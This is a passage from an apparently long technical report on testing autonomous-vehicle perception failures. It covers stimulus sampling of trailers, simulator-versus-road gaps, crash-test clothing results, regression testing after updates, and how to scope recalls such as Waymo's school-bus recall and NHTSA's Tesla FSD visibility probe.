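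Researchers in psychology have long made the same mistake. An experimenter might show that people read twenty particular nouns faster than twenty particular verbs, and conclude that people read nouns in general faster than verbs. According to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman raised the problem in 1964, and Herbert Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) made it prominent. A statistical analysis treats items as "fixed" if it assumes that only the tested ones are of interest, and as "random" if it treats them as a sample from a larger set. Wolsiefer explains that treating items as fixed supports conclusions about new participants only if they see exactly the same items. In the same way, the 1,000 runs can be used to predict the results of further runs at the same trailer.

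Nearly four decades after Clark's warning, *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) reported that researchers still seldom allowed for the sampling of items in their analyses. But treating items as fixed is sometimes appropriate, as R-bloggers notes. If engineers only want to know whether new software detects the trailer from the crash, that trailer is the right one to test.

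Statisticians can estimate how much information repeated runs contain. If N is the total number of runs and n the number per trailer, the runs are worth about

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, each with a different trailer. Here ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between trailers. It is 0 if every trailer has the same failure rate and 1 if the car always misses some trailers and never misses the rest. The table assumes a value of 0.2.

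| Trailers | Runs with each | Total runs | Worth in independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 93 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 96 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 172 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 556 |

Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 40 trailers instead of 20 nearly doubles the information they provide, while doubling the runs with each of the 20 trailers adds almost none. In a simulator, adding another trailer may take little more effort than adding another run, so there is rarely a good reason to test only one. The choice is harder on a test track because crews have to find and move real trailers.

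### What twenty clean trailers can show

If the car detects twenty different trailers in low sun without a miss, up to about 14% of trailers could still be affected, at 95% confidence. This comes from the earlier formula for runs without a miss, counting trailers instead of runs.

If a sample has more than 30 cases and none shows a failure, a well-known shortcut puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report a series of operations without a complication. If none of sixty trailers triggers the perception failure, up to about 5% of trailers could still be affected.

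The 14% limit holds only if the car would have missed any affected trailer at least once during the tests. If the car misses an affected trailer in only 30% of runs, there is a 34% chance that three runs with that trailer will show no misses, and the limit for twenty clean trailers rises to 21%. With nine runs per trailer, the limit falls to about 14.5%. Engineers therefore need enough runs per trailer to expose an intermittent failure, but beyond that they gain more from testing additional trailers than from adding runs.

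The calculation also assumes that the engineers drew the twenty trailers at random, which is the assumption they are most likely to violate. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, papers on choosing test items have tended to treat any set of items as a random sample. Twenty trailers borrowed from one haulage firm may all have the same paint and side panels, in which case the sample is closer in effect to one trailer than to twenty. Drawing from a national register would give every trailer an equal chance of selection, while sampling those that pass a roadside camera would favour the trailers that travel most, which is better for estimating how often a fleet of autonomous vehicles will meet an affected trailer.

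Random choice is less suitable for finding the cause. One pale trailer and one dark one differ in more than their paint, so the 70-point interaction could come from side panels that only the pale one has. Wells and Windschitl point out in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that an experimenter who fails to sample items may not have varied the thing the conclusion is about, so the meaning of the result can be in doubt as well as how widely it applies. To isolate colour, the engineers could cover the pale trailer in dark film and test it again, or compare several pale trailers with several dark ones. They should keep these hand-picked trailers out of any estimate of how many trailers are affected, because trailers chosen for looking troublesome would inflate it.

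### Fourteen objects beside the road

Bulat and colleagues, whose CARLA tests with parked cars appear in an earlier section, also ran a test that varied only the object. They placed fourteen objects one at a time at the roadside, each reaching 0.5 metres into the lane and leaving about 8 metres free. The objects included a mailbox, a traffic cone, a trampoline, a barbecue grill and a cardboard box. Five learned driving systems and a rule-based reference driver each made three runs per object.

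All six systems passed twelve of the fourteen objects cleanly in every run. The other two objects, a vending machine and a plastic chair, caused problems for two systems. TFv6 failed to pass each of them in two of three runs. BridgeDrive passed the chair every time, but in two of its three runs with the vending machine, it passed only after the time limit. The other three learned systems and the reference driver passed all fourteen objects, so whether an object causes problems depends on the software as well as the object.

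All four refusals in TFv6's 42 runs fell on two objects. If every run had been equally likely to produce a refusal, the four would have fallen on two objects or fewer only about 1% of the time. There are still too few refusals to give a failure rate for either object, since two refusals in three runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Bulat and colleagues cautiously suggest that the object was changing TFv6's decision and ask for more runs to confirm it, which seems right.

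The result bears on TFv6's refusals in the earlier test with a vending machine and two waste bins. Bulat and colleagues attributed those refusals to the clutter, but TFv6 also refused the vending machine when it was the only object, and it passed a single waste bin in all three runs. The vending machine alone may therefore explain some of the refusals.

The vending machine's effect also changes with the space around it. In another set of tests, it reached 0.49 to 0.68 metres into the lane and left as little as 2.32 metres free for a car 1.84 metres wide. TFv6 drove on instead of refusing and hit the machine in all 36 runs. So did SimLingo, which had passed the same machine in all three runs with 8 metres free. An engineer who had tested SimLingo only on the wide road would have concluded that the vending machine was harmless. The tests on the narrow road used no other object, so they cannot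 show whether either system would have avoided a mailbox in the same place.

Two more sets of tests compare gaps between different objects. Each figure is the gap width at which a system passes cleanly about half the time (the competence boundary from the earlier section).

| System | Between two parked cars | Between a vending machine and street barriers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 3.38 m | 2.44 m | 0.94 m |
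| HiP-AD | 2.51 m | 2.85 m | −0.34 m |

The minimum gap each system needs depends on the objects on either side. SimLingo needs nearly a metre more between parked cars than between the machine and the barriers, while HiP-AD needs a third of a metre less. These changes differ by 1.28 metres, which is the interaction between system and object type. A tester who used only parked cars would conclude that HiP-AD can manage narrower gaps than SimLingo, but using only the machine and barriers would lead to the opposite conclusion.

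The difference can't all be attributed to the objects, because the layouts also differed. The parked cars stood on both shoulders, while the machine stood on the left kerb and two barriers in a row narrowed the road from the right, so the systems had to steer a different path in each layout. The length of the gap and the shape of its edges may matter as much as the objects that formed it. Each system also had only three runs at each width. The reversal is large enough to take seriously, but separating the effect of the objects from that of the layout would require swapping the objects within the same layout.

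Bulat and colleagues chose the fourteen roadside objects from an initial 23. They rejected nine, seven of them because they tipped over, rolled, sank or fell through the road in the simulator. That was sensible, since an object that rolls away no longer reaches 0.5 metres into the lane. But it means the twelve objects that every system passed all stand still on their own, while real roads also have tyres, loose bags and fallen ladders. The tests also didn't vary the light, so we can't tell from them which of these objects would be affected by a low sun.

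### Clothing that people see and cars may not

In the night-time braking tests described in the previous section, which Kidd and Spivey ran for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), they used real cars and a fully crossed design, testing each of four outfits under each of three levels of street lighting. The cars approached the crossing dummy at 40 km/h (25 mph) with their low beams on. The outfits were black clothing, white clothing, a reflective jacket over black, and black with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and joints. The brightest lighting, 20 lux, is the level US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks.

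IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports the average percentage by which each car cut its speed before reaching the dummy. An average below 100% means the car hit the dummy in at least one run.

| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
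| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

The Subaru Forester stopped completely in every combination except reflective strips at 10 lux, where it averaged 82%.

For the Mazda, going from no street lighting to 20 lux added 54 points for black clothing and subtracted 6 for white, an interaction of 60 points. The reflective jacket did best on the unlit road, but at 20 lux black clothing did better than either the jacket or white clothing. For the Honda, white clothing did much better than black once there was any street lighting, while the reflective jacket eliminated the response entirely. Making a pedestrian more visible therefore does not always improve these cars' responses.

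Earlier research cited by Kidd and Spivey had found that reflective material on moving joints helps drivers recognise a person, because people easily recognise how a person walks. Yet strips placed this way gave the worst results for both the Honda and the Mazda. High beams helped both cars, so the results with the strips don't show that extra light is harmful. On the unlit road with black clothing, high beams raised the Honda's average from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

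The individual percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. The testers made up to three runs with the dummy starting from each side of the road, and stopped early if two runs in a row showed almost no braking or almost complete braking. Each percentage is therefore based on at most six runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests. The Honda's fall from 95% to 62% for white clothing as the light increased may be chance. Its complete lack of response to reflective clothing is much less likely to be chance, because it occurred with two outfits at all three light levels.

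All 167 runs also used the same jacket and arrangement of strips. Road workers usually wear strips on bright orange or yellow fabric, which might keep a person's outline intact where black does not. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested four other cars with clothing of that kind, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. The dummy again crossed in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h. Each car made five runs with each outfit by day and five at night with low beams and no street lighting. The table shows how many of each five runs ended without a collision.

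| Car | Day, standard | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

By day, the Accord avoided the dummy in both outfits, so a daytime test would not have revealed the problem. At night, it braked in three of five runs for standard clothing and in none for high-visibility clothing. This is weak evidence by itself because there were so few runs. If clothing made no difference, all three braking responses would occur with the standard outfit about 8% of the time. The CR-V's results make the finding more credible, although the CR-V is a different model and IIHS used different garments. The Malibu's results suggest the opposite, but they are equally weak evidence.

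The Tesla's daytime collisions should not be counted as missed pedestrians, because the car warned the driver in all five runs with standard clothing. It never braked automatically and slowed only because the test driver lifted off the accelerator after the warning. That was enough to avoid the dummy in three runs, but the car hit it in the other two. Recording only collisions would have misclassified those two runs as perception failures.

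Official ratings can miss this kind of failure because standard tests use a standard dummy. In the regular night-time rating that IIHS used before 2024, the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V earned "advanced", one of the better grades. Kidd and Spivey worry that fixed requirements for test dummies encourage carmakers to design narrowly for them, and suggest that testing organisations vary the clothing.

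## Whether a simulated boundary holds on the road and after a software update

Most of the dense failure maps in earlier sections came from simulators, because driving a real car at a trailer 15,000 times is impractical. A simulator can produce a failure that doesn't happen on the road, which wastes engineers' time, or miss one that does, which leaves a fault in cars that people use. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call these errors false alarms and false confidence. A simulator can also put the boundary in the wrong place.

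A misplaced boundary is harder to notice. Suppose a simulator puts the invented car's 50% boundary at a sun offset of 12° when the real one is at 15°. The simulation correctly shows that a low sun makes the car miss the pale trailer. If engineers compare the usual result at every offset from 0° to 40°, simulation and road agree over 37 of the 40 degrees, or 92.5%. But for 12 minutes of an equinox evening on the invented road, the car misses most pale trailers although the simulation predicts that it will detect them.

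Some simulators can't show a perception failure because they skip the camera. Fei and colleagues describe a common design in which the simulator takes the true positions of all objects, removes those out of view or hidden behind others, and passes the rest to the driving software. The software receives the trailer's position at every sun angle, so the low-sun failure cannot occur.

### Failures compared in simulation and reality

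Researchers rarely check whether simulated and real tests give the same result. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Researchers compared sensor data or perception results, such as detection accuracy, in 107 of them, but reported pass/fail or disengagement rates in only eight. Even with realistic images, a simulation can put the boundary in the wrong place, because a small error can change the result of a test that the car only just passes.

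Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared failures using a model car on indoor tracks with obstacles. They tested a neural network that steers directly from camera images and a modular system that finds obstacles with a depth sensor. Each system drove in full simulation, in reality and in two hybrid setups. In the vehicle-in-the-loop setup, the physical car received only simulated sensor data. In the mixed-reality setup, it used its own sensor data with virtual objects added. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the road.

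| System and test | Reality | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, same obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The simulator raised a false alarm in the first row and made the car look safer than it was in the other two. In the second row, the failure rate from vehicle-in-the-loop testing is about halfway between the simulated and real rates, but the car failed at a different obstacle than it did in the real test. Comparing only failure rates would have hidden this difference.

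With so few runs, a split as uneven as four failures to none would occur by chance about 8% of the time. But when the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true obstacle positions, it completed all eight runs in reality and all eight in simulation, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The failures in reality therefore came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy.

The gap may be smaller with a better setup. The simulator was not photorealistic, and the camera network was trained only on real images, so the simulated images differed from its training data.

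In tests with a small rover, simulation missed many more failures than it falsely predicted. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for patterns that make the rover leave its track when software adds them to its camera images. The researchers ran 60 patterns twice in simulation and compared both results with a physical run. The real rover failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons (95%) where the simulated rover failed, and in 28 of the 59 (47%) where the simulated rover succeeded.

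The 47% isn't a general estimate, because the search targeted harmful patterns and the real rover failed with 43 of the 60. The real track also had tighter turns and shorter straights than the simulated one, which was a large oval. The paper uses this difference to explain why the real rover usually left the track sooner, and it could also explain some of the 28 missed failures. A simulated failure was still a good reason to run a physical test, but the rover's success in simulation was poor evidence that it was safe.

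### Why simulated glare moves the boundary

Neither study varied the sun, but the earlier glare formula shows that a simulator could easily misplace that boundary. Glare falls with the square of the sun offset, so the boundary scales with the square root of the glare's strength. The invented car's boundary would move from 15° to 10.6° if the simulator made glare half as strong as it should be, and to 21.2° if it made glare twice as strong.

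Errors of this size are plausible. The sun's disc can be tens of thousands of times as bright as the sky around it, and a renderer that limits the brightest values before it calculates glare will make the glare too weak. Many renderers also imitate scattered light with "bloom", a soft glow around bright areas that looks convincing but may not match a given lens. A simulator with fixed exposure doesn't reproduce how the real camera responds to a bright sky. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, named lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour among the effects costly or difficult to reproduce.

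Image noise also affects whether a simulated boundary holds on the road. Fei and colleagues use a rule of thumb that a detector usually fails if an object's contrast is less than three times the image noise and usually succeeds if it is more than six times. If a simulator produced half the real noise, an object with a ratio of three on the road would have a ratio of six in simulation, so a likely miss would appear as a likely detection.

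These errors can also cancel out. Weak glare and excessive noise might together put the boundary at the correct 15° for a clean lens but at the wrong angle for a dusty one. Engineers should therefore compare the simulated glare, exposure and noise with the real camera's separately, as well as comparing detection rates. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a similar problem with vehicle motion, found by comparing a simulator with a real car. The simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other, because harder cornering makes a real car roll more. The defect was not visible in the simulated data or the real data alone.

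### Altering real recordings

Engineers can avoid some of these errors by starting from real images. The simplest method is to apply a standard distortion, such as noise or fog. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, found 38 types of distortion in the research literature and kept 32 for testing. All 32 exposed failures in the driver-assistance systems they tested. Some resemble real problems, such as extreme lighting or a partly blocked camera, but many, such as zigzag lines or swapped colour channels, have no obvious equivalent on the road.

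None of the 38 distortions simulates a low sun or the flare it causes. Artificial fog comes closest because it lowers contrast, but it doesn't depend on the sun's position. The researchers set each distortion's maximum strength by eye, just below the point where they could no longer understand the scene, so a failure at level 3 of 5 doesn't correspond to a sun offset or a visibility in metres. These distortions are useful for finding weaknesses, but a boundary measured with them doesn't directly show where perception would fail on the road.

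Generative models can make more natural-looking changes, such as turning a clear day into a rainy one. The same researchers excluded two kinds of model, one because it works reliably only on images like those it learned from, and the other because it often exaggerates textures and colours. If an edit meant to change only the light also gives a trailer new edges or a different shade, the detector's response can't be attributed to the light alone.

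Neural re-rendering keeps more of the original scene. In Gaussian splatting, a common version, a computer represents a recorded scene as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs in three dimensions, then adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. It can then draw the scene from a new position. *Real2Sim* (2026) models moving objects separately from the background, so engineers could remove or move a trailer. In one example, the reconstructed images closely match the recording, but the computer had used those same frames to build the scene. The match is evidence that the method can replay a recording accurately, but not that it can show the scene accurately under different sunlight.

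To move the sun in a recorded scene, the software has to work out how much light fell on each object and how much of it the paint reflected. Suppose the trailer's side has a luminance of 6,000 cd/m² in the recording. It would look the same whether it reflected 80% of about 23,600 lux or 40% of about 47,100 lux. If 30,000 lux falls on it in the edited scene, the 80% trailer would have a luminance of about 7,600 cd/m² and almost disappear against a sky at 8,000 cd/m², while the 40% trailer would have about 3,800 cd/m² and stand out. An error in estimating the paint's reflectance can therefore reverse the test result, even if the edited image looks natural. The engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* also said that Gaussian splatting still has trouble with materials and reflections.

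Engineers can check an editing method by recording the same trailer on the same road in high and low sun. They can then edit the high-sun recording to match the low-sun one and compare how often the detector misses the trailer in the edited recording and in the real low-sun recording. If the miss rates agree at several sun offsets, the method is credible for that camera and detector.

### A real car in a virtual scene

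Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024), in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities*, used vehicle-in-the-loop testing to study sun angles with a full-size car. They put a Toyota RAV4 on rollers and connected it to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Openpilot received images from the CARLA simulator instead of a camera and controlled the real car. The real car's measured speed and steering then moved the virtual car.

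When a real car had to stop for a stationary vehicle, many runs ended in a collision or close to one, while similar runs with a simulated car showed little danger. A simulated boundary based on whether the car stops in time could therefore be wrong even if the simulated perception were perfect.

Openpilot stopped most safely when the sun was 10° above the horizon and directly above the stationary vehicle, and Beck and colleagues could not explain why. They then ran its vision software alone on 333 combinations of sun height and direction. Openpilot overestimated the distance to the other vehicle by less when the sun was straight ahead, but its estimates were much worse when the sun was behind and to the right. Beck and colleagues attributed the worse estimates to shadows from roadside pillars.

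These results may reflect a real feature of openpilot or an error in how CARLA simulates the sun. The setup cannot distinguish the two, because the images bypassed the car's lens, sensor and exposure control, and there was no road test for comparison. Using a real car makes the braking realistic, but not the lighting. If the 333 runs were evenly spread, they were about 10° apart, which is close enough to find the unexpected effect of the shadows but too coarse to locate a boundary to within a few degrees.

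Beck and colleagues also varied CARLA's fog setting in 95 runs with the vision software. The software's distance estimates worsened steadily above about 40% of the maximum fog setting, and they estimated that the real car would begin to crash above 60%. Someone would have to convert CARLA's percentage into a visibility distance before it could guide a restriction on the road.

With mixed reality, engineers could drive towards a real low sun and add a virtual trailer to the camera images, which would remove the risk of hitting one. But the software that adds the trailer would also have to add glare to it. At the invented 15° boundary, glare raises the trailer's luminance from 6,000 to about 11,300 cd/m² and the sky's from 8,000 to about 13,300, which leaves a contrast of 0.15. If the software pastes in a trailer at 6,000, the contrast is 0.55 and the detector finds it easily. The method that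 worked well for the model car could therefore hide this failure.

### Cheaper simulators and several simulators

Schlichting, Boord and colleagues (*SAVME*, 2023) tried to learn which parts of a detailed simulator they could simplify without changing the outcome. The simulator had 16 quality settings, such as shadows, camera noise and the number of images per second. They ran each test at full quality and again with lower-quality settings. A lower-quality setting succeeded if both runs gave the same result, failure or no failure, and the lower-quality run stayed within a time limit. Over 500 rounds, the program favoured settings that had succeeded before. It also learned which traffic situations were most likely to produce failures.

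Limited to 30% of the full running time, the method found failures almost 18 times as fast as random testing at full quality. About a factor of four came from faster runs. The rest came from choosing better tests, since 74% of its runs produced a failure, compared with 17% for random testing. The speed-up therefore doesn't show how often the faster simulator agreed with the detailed one.

The best settings under that limit switched off bloom, shadows and camera noise, and cut the rate from ten images a second to two. Those choices may be harmless for the collisions that Schlichting and colleagues studied, but they would invalidate a test of glare. At two images a second, the invented car travels 10 metres between images, so three detections in a row would take at least 20 metres, instead of 2 metres at its normal rate. Engineers who use this method for the trailer should include low-sun tests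 near the boundary while the method is learning its settings, so that it is penalised for dropping the effects that matter. Even then, the simplified simulator can at best reproduce the detailed one, including its differences from the real road.

Using several simulators can help filter out false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This removes failures caused by a fault in one simulator, but it can also remove real ones. If only one of the three models lens flare properly, the rule would reject a real glare failure. Three simulators can also share a mistake, and Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues warn in their review that agreement between simulators does not show that they match reality.

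### A few track tests near the predicted boundary

Real tests are the only direct check, and where engineers place them matters more than how many they run. Suppose again that the simulator puts the invented boundary at 12°, while the real car follows the earlier curve, whose half-point is 15°. At 3°, the car misses the trailer in about 99% of runs on both curves, so real tests there can't show which is right. At 12°, the simulator predicts misses in 50% of runs, while the real rate is 82%. Ten real runs at 12° would produce eight or more misses about 73% of the time, compared with about 5% if the simulator were right.

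The sun won't stay at 12° for ten runs, but engineers can record its actual offset in each run and estimate how far the simulated curve has to shift to fit the results. This takes far fewer runs than measuring a whole curve. It works only if the simulated curve has roughly the right shape, so some runs should be several degrees to either side of 12° to check this.

Tests near the boundary can't reveal a separate failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce at all. The rover's 28 missed failures all occurred in tests where the simulator had predicted success. Engineers should reserve some track runs for conditions well outside the predicted envelope, including objects and lighting that the simulator simulates poorly.

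Safety can be a reason to test away from likely failures. In the stunt-driving study, researchers used simulation to choose where real tests carried the least risk, because a failed manoeuvre could roll the car. For a perception test, a soft target and a driver ready to brake make it easier to test where failures are likely.

### What changes when the software changes

These measurements apply to only one software version. Suppose the maker of the invented car retrains its detector on images of pale trailers in low sun. The new version may fail under fewer conditions, at different sun offsets, or with other objects. The table gives the share of runs in which the old version misses the trailer, and three invented results for the new version.

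| Trailer and sun offset | Old software | New: failure shrinks | New: failure moves | New: failure reappears elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale, 5° | 99% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Pale, 10° | 92% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Pale, 18° | 18% | 1% | 60% | 1% |
| Pale, 24° | 1% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Dark, 10° | 1% | 1% | 1% | 70% |

A regression test repeats old tests on new software. If engineers repeat only the first two rows, where the old software nearly always failed, all three new versions look equally good. Twenty runs without a miss at 10° would show that the failure rate there has fallen from 92% to at most about 14%. That is strong evidence of improvement at 10°, but it is no evidence about 18° or dark trailers.

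Points just outside the old boundary need testing because the old software was often only just succeeding there. Suppose the detector keeps anything with a confidence score of at least 0.5, and gives the pale trailer an average score of 0.55 at an offset of 18° and 0.90 at 35°. Retraining improves its detection of faint trailers but also causes false detections in patches of haze, so the maker raises the threshold to 0.6. If the scores at 18° and 35° haven't changed, the car still detects the trailer at 35° but now usually misses it at 18°, where it used to succeed in most runs.

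Like the classifier described earlier, which was retrained on unusual poses, the new detector may do well only on what it was trained on. Engineers should therefore reserve some failing scenes and some trailers for testing only.

An average can also hide new failures. Suppose engineers test the old and new versions at the same 400 points, and the new one repairs 60 failures and introduces 12. The total falls by 48, but the 12 new failures may all involve dark trailers. Engineers should list the points where the result changed in either direction and repeat those tests, because a single result can also change by chance. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco found that training with distorted images significantly improved performance in unfamiliar environments, but this doesn't show that performance improved in every condition.

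If the maker updates the simulator and the driving software together, either could have moved the failure boundary. Running the old software in the new simulator shows how much of the shift comes from the simulator.

The correction from track tests may also stop working after a software update. In the model-car study, the same simulator made the camera network look worse than it was and the depth-sensor system look better, so the gap between simulated and real results depends on the driving software as well as the simulator. A retrained detector may rely less on the trailer's outline and more on its wheels or shadow, which the simulator may reproduce more or less accurately. If the old software needed a shift of 3°, the new software may need a different one. Engineers can reuse their measurements of the lens and the sensor if neither has changed, but they need new track runs near the new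 boundary.

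## How widely to draw the limits for a recall or a restriction

Once engineers have measured a boundary, the maker must use it to set the limits of both the recall and the operating restriction. The recall notice describes the failure that the maker must repair, and the restriction names the conditions in which the cars may not drive until it is repaired. Either can be too narrow or too wide. If the invented maker bars driving at sun offsets below 10°, the car will still miss most pale trailers at 12°. If it bars all daylight driving, passengers lose a service that works well at noon. If the recall notice describes the failure as "poor visibility", engineers may work on fog when the real weakness is pale trailers against a bright sky.

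### Weighing a miss against an hour of lost service

The costs of the two errors determine the level t at which a restriction should begin. Suppose a car meets n pale trailers per hour, misses each with probability p, and causes an average harm h per miss. Keeping the car parked costs c per hour. Parking it is worthwhile if n·p·h is greater than c, so the restriction should cover every point where

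p(x) > c / (n·h).

Suppose parking a car costs $30 an hour, the car would meet one pale trailer per 100 hours of driving, and a miss costs $1 million on average, counting many harmless misses and a few fatal ones. The threshold failure rate is then 0.3%. The earlier logistic curve falls to that rate at 26.6°, so the car should stay parked for the last 106 minutes before sunset on the invented road at an equinox.

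The harm figure is little better than a guess, but if the true figure is ten times as high, the limit moves out by only 4.6°, or 18 minutes. If the curve fell a third as steeply, the same error would move the limit by nearly 14°. Makers therefore need good estimates of harm mainly when the boundary is gradual.

The failure rate is harder to establish, because showing that it is below 0.3% at a single offset takes about 1,000 clean runs. A cautious maker would restrict driving wherever it has fewer. Strictly applied, this rule would prohibit driving even at noon if engineers had made only 20 runs at that time. To avoid this, they have to use what they know about the cause. If glare causes the misses, a failure rate measured at 30° is a reasonable upper limit for 60°, because glare weakens as the offset grows.

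### Describing the outcome or the cause

A maker can describe a failure by its outcome ("the car may not brake for a trailer in low sun") or by its cause ("the detector discards pale vehicles when glare lowers their contrast").

The best argument for describing the outcome is that investigators know it from the start, while the cause may remain uncertain for years. At least four explanations fitted the Williston crash, and a notice about cars that fail to brake for crossing trucks would have covered them all. Describing the outcome also makes it possible to test the repair without relying on the maker's theory of the cause.

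NHTSA (2026) described failures very broadly in a July letter to developers of driverless cars. The letter listed cars that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. These failures probably have several causes, since smoke hides things and flares are designed to stand out. NHTSA nevertheless called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448, and rejected the idea that they are rare edge cases. Such a broad description makes sense as a demand on developers, because a blocked ambulance is delayed whatever the cause. It is less useful as a guide to repair, because better smoke detection won't correct a failure to respond to traffic cones.

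Waymo's 2025 school-bus recall shows why it helps to describe a failure by its cause. Waymo told NHTSA that its software has features that keep the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus moved off because the software wrongly classified them as blocking it or another priority vehicle. Waymo could therefore limit the recall to software from that release until the repair of 5 November, and explain why older versions with the same features had not behaved this way. The cause also suggests a test with a stopped school bus and a public bus waiting behind the car, which the outcome alone would not suggest.

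A recall or restriction defined by the cause of a failure will miss failures that have a second cause. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, all from before the update had reached every car, but it filed its report only 23 days after the roll-out ended, which left little time to notice a recurrence. Its engineers had found the problem by analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped school buses. That rate includes every such pass, whatever the cause, so it would also reveal a second cause and is the better measure of whether the repair worked.

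### A warning that came too late

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) began with crashes and later concentrated on one function of the system. FSD is a driver-assistance system that observes the road only with cameras and requires the driver to supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA described the problem as a failure of FSD's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

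KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* reports that on 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis, a required step before it can seek a recall. By then the investigation covered nine crashes and 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and NHTSA planned to analyse six more incidents. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem as the failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla developed this system when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021.

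In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The investigation therefore concerns two failures, losing the vehicle ahead and failing to warn the driver in time, which occur under different ranges of conditions. The dangerous conditions are those in which FSD is likely to lose the vehicle ahead and doesn't warn the driver in time. Tesla can reduce them by making the cameras and software better at finding vehicles or by improving the warning. The 2024 description covers both failures. Under the 2026 description, a car that still loses vehicles in glare but warns its driver early would count as repaired. That is defensible for a system with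 an attentive driver, but not for a robotaxi without one.

A warning also has to come much earlier than automatic braking. Suppose a driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the alert and press the brake. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 60 metres before the driver brakes, so an alert 60 metres from a trailer leaves no room to slow down. If the driver then brakes at 6 m/s², the alert has to come at least 93 metres from the trailer for the car to stop in time. Engineers who reused the 60-metre criterion from the earlier tests would count warnings that come too late as successes.

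Tesla began developing an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. So the update might not have prevented those three, and the other six would probably have happened anyway. A recall limited to the conditions that the update handles would therefore be too narrow. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

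The count of nine crashes may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often FSD drove through glare or fog and encountered a vehicle there.

### The measurements that NHTSA requested

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, it asks for the maximum distances at which FSD detects and classifies an object, and how accurately FSD measures relative speed, in each of four conditions: clear and well lit, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla must state the measurements that go with its figures, such as the visibility range or the density of the fog. If Tesla doesn't have these figures, it must supply comparable test data or explain what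 performance it expects and why.

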